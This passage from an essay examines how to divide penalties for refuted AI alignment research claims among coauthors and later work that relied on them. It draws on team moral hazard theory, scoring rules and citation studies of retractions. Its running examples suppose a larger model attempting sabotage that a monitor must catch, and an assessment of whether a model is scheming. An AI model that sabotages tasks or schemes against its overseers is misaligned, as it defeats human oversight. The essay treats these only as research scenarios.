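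Changing the shares doesn't solve this. An author gains from doing the check only if they bear more than 2/3.6, or 56%, of the penalty, and two people can't both bear more than half. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for workers whose employer sees only what the team produces. Border (2004), in notes titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why no scheme that divides exactly what the team produces among its members can lead everyone to make the best effort. Since nobody can tell who slacked off, every member must lose enough from a fall in output to be deterred from slacking. Those losses add up to several times the fall in output, but under such a scheme the members' losses can only add up to the fall itself.

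Holmstrom's solution is to let an outsider run a scheme whose payments don't have to sum to a fixed total. Border's example is a bonus that each member receives only if the team reaches its target. The funder could hold back a bonus of 7 for each author and pay it only if the claim passes its test. A check would then be worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 to the author who makes it, just over its cost. Rasmusen (1987) warns in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that such schemes can fail when people dislike risk. Even careful authors will sometimes lose the bonus.

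If the judges can tell who skipped a check, they can solve the problem by giving that person the full penalty of 12. Otherwise, giving every author the full penalty creates the right incentive for each of them, as long as 12 is a fair measure of the harm.

In *An index to quantify scientific debt*, Zena (2026) proposes such a rule for papers that journals retract, or withdraw after publication. For each retracted paper, every coauthor's "debt" would rise by the journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite that journal. Zena argues that this is fair because the *h*-index, a popular measure of a researcher's success, already gives every coauthor full credit. (A researcher has an *h*-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Zena also expects coauthors to check each other's data more carefully if they all face the same penalty.

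The symmetry with credit is a good argument, but the expected benefit depends on whether coauthors can check each other's work. An expert on model internals may be unable to judge a colleague's statistics. In a team of ten, having everyone check everyone else would take 90 checks, most of them duplicates. A full charge may lead people to avoid large projects instead of checking each other's work.

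### Separate reports

Coauthors don't have to share a loss if each states their own probability. Suppose three coauthors assign the claim probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and each reports their own number.

| Report | Brier loss if the claim is true | Brier loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Nobody has to work out who did what, and each author minimises their own expected loss by reporting honestly. Readers also learn that one of the three people who know the work best has serious doubts about it, which they couldn't tell from a joint report of 0.8.

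However, the Brier loss rewards authors for knowing whether a claim is true, not for making sure that it is. An author who raises a claim's chance of being true from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts their expected loss from 0.24 to 0.09. But an author who raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 increases their expected loss from 0.16 to 0.25, because they are now less certain of the outcome. To give each author a reason to check the work, the funder can add a fixed charge that every author pays if the claim is refuted. Honesty still gives the best expected score, because the charge doesn't depend on what the author reported.

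Separate reports also let authors feign doubt. An author could put their name on an exciting paper but report 0.6, hoping to share the credit if the claim holds up and to look wise if it doesn't. The scoring rule discourages this, because an author who believes 0.95 but reports 0.6 raises their expected loss by 0.35², or about 0.12. The deterrent is weaker if people remember only the doubters who turned out to be right. Suppose that, after a refutation, the praise for having doubted is worth as much to an author as cutting their Brier loss by 1 − q, where q is the probability they reported. An author who believes 0.8 then does best by reporting 0.7. Publishing every report alongside the paper would help, because a doubter would then give up some of the credit from the start.

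Coauthors may also feel pressure to agree, and the scoring rule can add to it. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that people with different beliefs can always improve their combined score by all giving the same report. With the Brier loss, the best common report is the average of their beliefs, which is 0.783 here.

| | Total loss if the claim is true | Total loss if it is false |
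|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.203 | 1.903 |
| Everyone reports 0.783 | 0.141 | 1.841 |

The authors save 0.062 in total by all reporting their average, whether the claim is true or false. The saving grows with the square of their disagreement, so they are most tempted to do this when readers would most want to know that they disagree. But if the claim is false, the doubter's own loss rises from 0.36 to 0.61, so this author would want compensation from the others. A laboratory that pays all its authors' charges doesn't have to arrange compensation, and it is certain to save money by telling everyone to report the average.

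*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) shows that a funder can rule out such guaranteed gains by making each person's payment depend on everyone's reports. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) gives two payment schemes under which a group can't raise even its expected reward by colluding. Both results are mathematical, and neither accounts for a junior researcher's fear of contradicting the head of the laboratory. With that problem, it would probably help more if an outsider collected the reports privately and published them all at once, and if employers didn't pay the charges.

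### Honorary authors and AI systems

Splitting a penalty equally encourages papers to list honorary authors, who did little or none of the work. Adding one honorary author to the lie-detector paper would cut each person's share of the penalty from 4 to 3, and adding nine would cut it to 1. Under a full charge, the extra names wouldn't reduce anyone else's penalty, and each honorary author would risk a penalty of 12 for a claim they can't judge. If authors report separately, an honorary author also has to state a probability. They could copy a colleague's, but they would still face the fixed charge.

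AI systems raise a different problem because they can do much of the work but can't bear a penalty. Suppose an AI agent labelled the training examples and could have avoided the mistake by itself. If the judges include it in the Shapley calculation as a fourth author, the shares become 5 for the agent, 5 for author 1, and 1 each for authors 2 and 3. The human authors' total penalty falls from 12 to 7, so they could lower their penalties by giving more of the work to AI agents and checking less of it.

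The judges should therefore leave the agent out of the division and count checking its output as part of the care expected of the human authors. The shares in the example then return to 8, 2 and 2. The funder can still ask the agent for a probability and score it, because researchers could use a record of past losses to judge how far to trust that model's confidence. All copies of a model should share one record.

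If AI agents wrote almost all of a paper, it may have no human author who understands it well enough to report a probability. The person who decides to publish it could then take on the full penalty. If nobody is willing to, readers have some reason to trust the paper less.

### How scientists divide blame after a retraction

Science has no formula for dividing blame, but researchers do punish scientists for a retraction by citing their other work less. Several studies have measured this by comparing citations to the scientists' earlier papers with citations to similar papers by other people. The earlier papers haven't changed, so a drop in citations probably reflects a loss of trust in the scientist.

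*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied 667 retracted papers from many fields, leaving out authors with more than one retraction. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, each of the authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of its citations a year. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five years or more. An average author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost nearly as many citations a year as the retracted paper.

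*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined how this loss is divided among coauthors. It followed 732 authors of 276 retracted papers, again excluding repeat offenders and self-reported errors. Eminent authors lost few citations or none, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had an eminent coauthor. The loss was smaller when coauthors had no earlier publications.

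Jin and colleagues explain this pattern with Bayes' rule. Readers know that someone made a mistake but not who, so they rely on what they already thought of each author. In an illustration with invented numbers, reliable researchers ruin 1% of their papers and unreliable ones 10%. A newcomer has a 50% chance of being reliable, and a famous professor a 99% chance. If their joint paper turns out to be wrong, the probability that the newcomer is reliable falls to 16%, while the professor's falls only to 98%. If the newcomer had written the paper with another newcomer, the first newcomer's probability would have fallen only to 30%.

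Jin and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation, that senior authors plan the research and junior ones do the analysis, where errors are more likely. The results hardly changed when they accounted for each author's position in the author list, which usually reflects their role. Authors who were unknown when the paper came out but eminent by the time of the retraction also seemed to lose few citations, if any.

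*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared 376 medical researchers who had a retraction with 759 who had published in the same journals. Earlier work by the researchers with a retraction lost about 10% of its citations. The table shows how the loss depended on the author's standing and the reason for the retraction.

| | Honest mistake | Misconduct |
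|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter of authors | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Other authors | 9.2% | 9.5% |

Eminent authors lost much more after misconduct than after a mistake. They also seem to have lost more after misconduct than less eminent authors did, but this evidence is weaker because the groups are small.

The two studies made different comparisons. Jin and colleagues compared coauthors on the same paper, so their less eminent authors could include students. Azoulay and colleagues excluded students and usually studied one author per paper, typically the head of the laboratory. Even their "other authors" were established faculty. A professor could therefore lose less than a student on the same paper, while a famous professor could lose more than an ordinary one after a scandal.

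The studies also covered different kinds of retraction. Azoulay and colleagues included people with several retractions, which point more clearly to a culprit. Jin and colleagues examined such cases separately and found that the author shared by the retracted papers lost many citations, the other authors gained some, and earlier reputation made no clear difference. They suggest that the culprit was usually obvious in Azoulay and colleagues' cases too. But Azoulay and colleagues found that blame was unambiguous for only 24 of their 376 authors. Readers may have assumed that the head of the laboratory was responsible, or heard more about scandals involving famous people.

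Either way, a junior author who doubted a claim from the start has no way to show it. A separate report of 0.6, dated before publication, would give readers the evidence they lack when they rely on reputation.

A retraction may harm junior authors more by ending their careers than by reducing their citations. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied 14,579 authors of retracted papers. Among those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors whose first paper was at most three years old were much more likely to leave at that point. Because many young researchers leave science anyway, Memon and colleagues also matched 2,743 of the authors with similar researchers who had no retraction. The authors with a retraction still left earlier, but those who kept publishing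 later had more collaborators than their matches.

Some of the penalty falls on people who had nothing to do with the retracted paper. According to *Exploring Structural Dynamics in Retracted and Non-Retracted Author's Collaboration Networks* (2024), Hussinger and Pellens found that past collaborators of researchers who committed misconduct lost 8–9% of their citations.

Most refuted alignment claims will never lead to a retraction, and without one, their authors may face almost no penalty. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) compared lead authors whose papers had drawn a published critical letter with similar authors in the same journals. It found no strong evidence that the criticism affected how much they published afterwards. Without a formal score, an alignment researcher who is wrong could therefore face very little penalty or, if the error led to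 a retraction, far too much.

### Honest errors and self-correction

An honest author will sometimes be wrong. Someone who publishes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, has a 64% chance of publishing at least one that is false. The Brier loss already penalizes such errors, and a single refutation is almost no evidence of dishonesty. Inventing data, by contrast, warrants an investigation and penalties from the author's employer.

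Zena's index treats invented data and honest mistakes alike because false information does the same damage whatever its cause. That makes sense for measuring damage but not for preventing it. A heavier penalty can deter people from inventing data, but careful people will still make mistakes, and the penalty gives them a reason to hide their errors. If the penalties differ, though, people who invented data will call it a mistake. Azoulay and colleagues note that retraction notices often blur the difference, partly to avoid lawsuits. Independent judges should therefore decide whether the data were invented, and apply only the ordinary score when they can't tell.

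Authors are often the first to discover their own mistakes. Suppose author 1 finds the wrong labels a month after publication, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else ever will. Author 1's expected penalty is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for keeping quiet, compared with the full 12 for reporting the error. To make reporting the better choice, the funder has to set the penalty for a self-reported error below 2.4. In general, it has to be below the full penalty multiplied by the chance that someone else would have found the mistake. This needn't weaken the deterrent against carelessness, because a careless author who kept quiet would also have expected a penalty of only 2.4.

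The funder should reduce the fixed charge for self-reported errors, not the Brier loss. If it halved the Brier loss for those errors, an author who believed a claim with probability 0.7 and expected to catch any mistake personally would do best by reporting 0.82. If the funder uses the corrected charge for claims that can be refuted but never confirmed, an author who corrects their own error should receive the ordinary Brier loss instead. With a report of 0.7 and a 20% chance of detection, that loss is 0.49, while the corrected charge is 2.09. An author who knows the claim is false and keeps quiet also has an expected loss of 0.49, so even a small further reduction makes reporting the error the better choice.

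Scientists seem to be lenient towards authors who correct themselves. Lu and colleagues found no significant loss of citations to the earlier work of authors who had reported their own errors, although the retracted papers lost over 80% of their citations whoever reported the error. This may be a reward for honesty, but Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may also be more innocent, so the study can't show that an author with a serious error would be forgiven for admitting it.

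An author could abuse the reduced charge by keeping quiet about an error until a critic is about to publish it, then confessing to receive a charge of 2.4 instead of 12. The reduction should therefore end once an outsider has raised the problem with any of the authors or has started a test that would reveal it. Authors could also rush out a weak claim, use it to win a job or a grant, and correct it afterwards. The funder can limit this by holding back part of the grant and listing every correction in the author's public record.

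A deadline for corrections would discourage people who find an error late, though it would be simpler. Zena first considered doubling a retraction's penalty after two years and eventually quadrupling it, but noticed that an author who found an honest mistake after ten years might then hesitate to report it. Zena's revised version for authors never exceeds the normal penalty and discounts it for roughly the first 18 months.

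The reduction should also apply to every coauthor who signs the correction promptly. If only the person who found the error received it, the other two would still face the full penalty of 12 and would have good reason to talk that person out of reporting the error.

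## Charging later work that relied on a refuted claim

Other researchers may build on a claim before a test refutes it. Suppose a team publishes a lie-detecting probe and claims that it will still work on models ten times larger than the ones in its experiments. Three later papers cite the claim. One mentions it in the introduction. In another, researchers use the team's recipe to train a probe for sycophancy and measure how well that probe works. In the third, a team builds a monitor on the original probe and claims that the monitor will catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts by a much larger model.

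*Reliance* is how much a later claim depends on an earlier one being true. Only the monitor team relies on the claim. If the probe fails on larger models, the monitor will probably fail too, but the sycophancy result still stands.

A case from chemistry shows how easily people confuse these relations. In 2019, chemists reported that a widely used set of scripts for working out molecular structures gave different answers on different operating systems. One news headline warned of errors in more than 100 studies. Fu and Schneider, in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, examined ten papers that the chemists had named as affected and concluded that six were not. One cited the scripts' protocol only as an earlier success, two used a step that came before the faulty script, and three cited it to justify a way of fitting a line to data that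 the protocol had taken from another paper. The other four used the faulty step to support their main findings, but even those findings were wrong only if the researchers had run the script on an affected operating system, and the papers didn't mention which system they used.

Using a method counts as reliance on a refuted claim only if the claim concerns the part of the method that the later researchers used. Fu and Schneider call a citation a *keystone* if the argument for a paper's main finding would weaken without it. Identifying keystones required a trained chemist, though *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers* (Fu, Schneider and Blake, 2021) proposes a way to automate the search.

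### Does the conclusion survive without the premise?

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, and has a practical test for how much a review relied on studies that were later retracted. Its *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* sets aside retracted studies that the review cites only as background. For the rest, the reviewers work out how much of the data came from the retracted studies, repeat the analysis without them, and check whether the main results change in direction, size or certainty.

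There is no agreement on how large a change matters. While Cochrane was developing the test, some people said they would retract a review if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, and others said they would require more than 50%. According to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*, just under 1% of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews include retracted studies in their analyses. Removing four retracted studies from one of these reviews, on a fertility treatment, did not change its overall findings.

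Most conclusions survive when the retracted studies they relied on are removed. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) repeated 3,902 pooled analyses without the retracted trials they had included. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of them and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Analyses that pooled fewer studies changed more often. CRESS, a French research centre, reports a smaller exercise in which 96% of 166 recalculated effects stayed within their original margins of error. But 14% of the reviews would have needed a clinically meaningful change to the findings in their abstracts. The survival rate depends on what counts as surviving, so a claim record should define that in advance.

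Most alignment papers don't pool data in this way, so nobody can simply rerun the numbers without the premise. The later authors can instead state two probabilities for their conclusion B, one on the assumption that premise A is true and one on the assumption that it is false. The difference measures reliance:

Pr(B given A) − Pr(B given not-A)

If the monitor team gives its claim a probability of 0.9 with a working probe and 0.2 without one, its reliance is 0.7. The 0.2 must assume that A is false, not just that A has lost its support. If a journal retracted the probe paper because its data was used without permission, the probe might still work.

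Reliance on A decreases with each step along a chain of claims. If each claim relies only on the one before it, with a reliance of 0.7 each time, then a claim two steps from A relies on it at 0.49, and a claim six steps away at 0.12. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with harm growing over as many as six steps of indirect citation. But it tracks citations, and a paper may cite another without relying on it.

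### How science treats neighbouring and later work

Scientists already penalise work close to a retracted paper, whether or not it relied on that paper. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and about 60,000 articles on the same topics that had come out before the retractions. These related articles lost 5 to 10% of their citations compared with other articles in the same journals, and the loss grew over time. It was greater after fraud than after an honest mistake. Retractions that didn't cast doubt on the findings, such as those for plagiarism, had no broad effect. New publications and government funding in the affected fields also fell.

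Each related article lost about a tenth as large a share of its citations as the retracted paper did. There were about 54 related articles for every retraction, so if people cited each one about as often as the retracted paper, together they lost roughly five times as many citations.

Azoulay and colleagues identified related articles by topic keywords rather than citation links, so an article could lose citations without having used the retracted result. Readers may have learned that the whole topic was less promising, or they may have feared for their own reputations. Citations fell more after fraud, and scientists in industry reacted much less than academics. Both findings suggest that reputation played a part.

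Retracted papers are still cited after they are retracted. *On the shoulders of fallen giants* (Woo and Walsh) found that 38 to 44% of citations to retracted papers came after the retraction, and that these later citations were more likely to come from distant fields. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) found that two years after retraction, retracted papers still received about half as many citations as similar papers. In one earlier study, only 5.4% of citations made after a retraction mentioned it. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose a larger share of their citations after retraction, so readers may be more likely to hear about the retraction of a famous result.

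Many of these late citations probably don't rely on the refuted claim. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy describes an examination of citations to 20 retracted papers, which found that most of the citing researchers either seemed to know about the retraction or weren't building on the findings. Systematic reviews do build on the studies they pool, yet *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% were corrected after a retraction.

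Citing retracted work is still a warning sign. Mohasel Arjomandi recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work that journals had retracted by January 2024, then counted how many of the 10.5 million were themselves retracted up to October 2026. Papers that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of being retracted compared with other papers from the same journal and year. But journals retracted only about 0.3% of the papers that cited retracted work, and 84% of all the papers they retracted had cited none. A funder who charged authors for the citation alone would almost always be charging people whose own papers had not been retracted.

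### Should later authors pay?

Some people would not penalize later authors who relied on the claim in good faith. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that having good reasons to think others have good reasons to believe something can be enough to give a person good reasons to believe it too. Researchers who had to recheck everything they used would never finish a paper. Cochrane similarly says that retracting a review is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Authors who expect no penalty also have less reason to defend a refuted premise. But they have little reason to prefer a well-tested premise to a convenient one, even though they get credit if the result holds up.

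Charging later work in proportion to its reliance on a refuted claim would give researchers a reason to choose their premises carefully, or to add a second line of evidence that doesn't need the premise. But someone has to measure that reliance. Researchers will understate it if the funder takes their word for it, and outside assessors would face the same disagreement over thresholds as Cochrane.

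The third possibility is to charge authors for failing to check. Budd, an information scientist, discusses citations to retracted medical papers and argues that scientists have a special responsibility to combat disinformation. Authors have little excuse for missing a retraction, since looking it up takes minutes. But if 40 teams rely on one claim, requiring each to repeat the experiment would produce 40 repeats where one or two good ones might do. In alignment, the check may need a model that only its developer can run, or one that nobody has built.

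A fixed penalty for failing to check makes sense when a refutation was already public and the authors ignored it. In all other cases, a funder can ask later authors how confident they are in the premise and score their answer. Authors who were too confident in a weak premise then score worse, and nobody has to decide how much checking was enough.

### Splitting the logarithmic loss along a chain

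The logarithmic loss is especially convenient for this. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established practice.

The probe team, which is upstream, reports a probability of 0.9 for premise A, that its probe works on larger models. The monitor team makes three reports of its own:

- 0.8 for A
- 0.9 for its conclusion B if A is true
- 0.2 for B if A is false

Each team's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a test refutes A, the probe team's penalty is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and the monitor team's is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If the monitor then fails its own test, the monitor team's penalty increases by −ln 0.8 = 0.22. This increase is small because the team had already said that the monitor would probably fail without a working probe.

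The monitor team gave the combined outcome, with A and B both false, a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Its loss on that outcome is

−ln(0.2 × 0.8) = −ln 0.2 − ln 0.8 = 1.61 + 0.22 = 1.83

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the parts always add up to the loss on the whole, whatever the outcome.

| A | B | Probe team | Monitor team, for A | Monitor team, for B | Monitor team, total |
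|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| True | False | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.53 |
| False | True | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| False | False | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.83 |

A scorer who treated A and B as unrelated would penalize the monitor team twice for one mistake. The team's overall probability for B is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the team would be penalized −ln 0.24 = 1.43 when the monitor failed, on top of 1.61 for A, for a total of 3.04. Of that, 1.20 is a second penalty for trusting the probe.

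The total also doesn't depend on which claim the scorer settles first. If the monitor fails before anyone has tested the probe, the scorer charges the team 1.43 immediately. When a later test refutes A, the scorer charges another 0.41, which again makes 1.83. With the Brier loss, the total does depend on the order. If A is true and B is false, the monitor team's total is 0.85 when the scorer settles A first and 1.02 when the scorer settles B first.

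The rule has two weaknesses. As with the truth serum, the funder must keep reports within a range such as 1% to 99% to prevent infinite losses. And the report of 0.2 counts only if A is false, so a team that is almost sure of A has little reason to think hard about that report.

Multiplying the monitor team's charge for A by its stated reliance of 0.7 would ruin the incentive to be honest, because the team could shrink the charge by claiming to rely less on the probe. It would do best by reporting 0.80 and 0.71 for B instead of 0.9 and 0.2, which would lower its stated reliance from 0.7 to 0.09.

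### Forty papers that rest on one claim

Suppose 40 teams build on the probe, and each makes the same three reports as the monitor team. When a test refutes A, the probe team receives a penalty of 2.30, and the other teams receive a combined penalty of 40 × 1.61 = 64.4. No team is penalized twice, but the total penalty for relying on the claim is 28 times the penalty for making it.

Those charges are a reasonable measure of each team's judgement, but they look excessive as fines. A funder could instead charge each later team the difference between its loss on A and the probe team's loss. A team that repeated the probe team's 0.9 would then pay nothing for A, as the good-faith position recommends. A team that reported 0.8 would gain 0.69 if A proved false and pay 0.12 if it proved true. Later teams would still do best to report the probability they believe, because they can't change the number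 that the funder subtracts. A team that checked the probe, found a flaw and lowered its report to 0.3 would gain 1.95 if A proved false, so teams can benefit from checking even though they don't have to.

If one team wrote all 40 papers, the scorer should charge it for A only once. If all 40 conclusions failed, the team's total under the original rule would be 1.61 + 40 × 0.22, or about 10.5, compared with 73.3 if A were charged in every paper. This assumes that the conclusions have nothing in common except A. If they share anything else, the team has to state each probability given the results of the earlier papers.

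Charging the probe team more because so many people relied on its claim would probably encourage teams to overstate their confidence. True claims probably attract more followers, since researchers tend to give up on methods that don't work for them. Suppose true claims attract 40 later papers on average and false ones 20. If the funder multiplied the loss by the number of later papers, an upstream author who believed a claim with probability 0.7 would do best by reporting 0.82.

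Readers of the 40 papers need to know about the shared premise too. If A is true, about 36 of the 40 conclusions should hold, but if A is false, only about eight should. So there is a 20% chance that most of the conclusions are wrong. A reader who treated the papers as independent would put that chance at less than one in a thousand.

### When the conclusion outlives its premise

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the monitor in 2028 and finds that it catches 93% of sabotage attempts. In 2029, another test refutes the claim about the probe. The monitor must have worked for some other reason, perhaps because it also reads the model's visible text.

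The monitor team's penalty is 0.27 in 2028 and 2.94 in 2029, for a total of 3.22. If the monitor had failed, the total would have been only 1.83. This is correct as a forecasting score, because the team was wrong about both the probe and how much the monitor needed it. If the team had given the monitor a 0.7 chance of working without the probe, its total penalty would have been 1.97.

The funder should use this loss only to judge the monitor team's forecasting. It makes no sense to use it to penalize the research, because the penalty would be larger if the monitor works. Any fixed penalty for publishing a refuted claim should fall on the probe team, since the monitor team's own claim was true.

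The laboratory's confirmation must not depend on A. If the laboratory used the same probe to decide which actions counted as sabotage, refuting A would make it uncertain again whether the monitor works.

### A safety assessment built on many results

A safety assessment may rely on ten papers that share one doubtful assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the assumption is the persona selection model, a framework for understanding how AI agents behave. An assessor who names this assumption as premise A might give it a probability of 0.8, and give the verdict "not scheming" a probability of 0.98 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false. If the premise and the verdict both turn out to be false, the assessor's log penalty is 1.61 for the premise plus 0.36 for the verdict, or 1.97 in total. An assessor who treats the ten papers as independent and reports 0.999 for the verdict gets a penalty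 of 6.91.

Describing every possible dependence among ten results would take 1,023 probabilities. If the results depend on each other only through A, 21 are enough, one for A and two for each result. Bowkis and colleagues mention that recent work on safety cases proposes using Bayesian belief networks to map such dependences. In these networks, each claim's probabilities depend only on its direct premises. For any such network, the logarithmic loss is a sum with one term for each claim.

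But the original rule gives assessors a reason to hide their premises. With the monitor team's numbers, an honest author expects a loss of 0.55 from reporting on B alone and 0.86 from reporting on A as well, because every extra report adds some loss. Subtracting the upstream author's loss on A lowers the expected total to 0.32, so the author does better by naming the premise. An author could abuse this by asking a friend to publish an absurd report for them to beat, so when the upstream authors aren't trustworthy, the subtracted loss should come from an independent forecast.

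None of this helps with a premise that nobody wrote down. If the whole field assumes something without noticing, the scorer can't split the loss, so the assessor takes all of it and the ten teams that made the same assumption lose nothing. If nobody can ever settle the premise, the scorer has no outcome from which to calculate a charge.

### Could credit schemes carry penalties?

Deep Funding, a scheme for paying open-source software developers, already distributes money using a map of which projects depend on which. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), the aim is to work out how much of a project's success is due to each project it builds on. AI models suggest a weight for each link, and human jurors check a random sample of the weights. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a related design, a market in which bots, models and traders bet on how valuable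 a jury would judge each project to be to Ethereum, a blockchain platform. A trial in late 2025 used 700 expert comparisons among 45 projects, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

The same map could show which papers a refuted claim might affect, but the weights would make poor penalties. Credit shares have to add up to 100% because the money for credit is limited, but measures of reliance don't. If the monitor needs both a working probe and an accurate test set, losing either one would ruin it, so its reliance on each could be close to 100%. A dependency's share of the credit for a success is also a poor guide to its share of the blame for a failure. A piece of software might deserve 30% of the credit for a program that works and none of the blame for a bug elsewhere in it.

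Developers want others to list their project as a dependency if that brings them money, but authors who might be charged for a refuted premise would rather leave it off the list, even though they know their paper's premises best.

The random checks are more useful. A funder could pick a few papers at random, ask jurors whether each conclusion would survive if its main premise were false, and compare their answers with the probabilities the authors reported. The jurors would also need good incentives. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of collecting judgements for Deep Funding, describes incentive problems among jurors, even though those jurors were only dividing credit.
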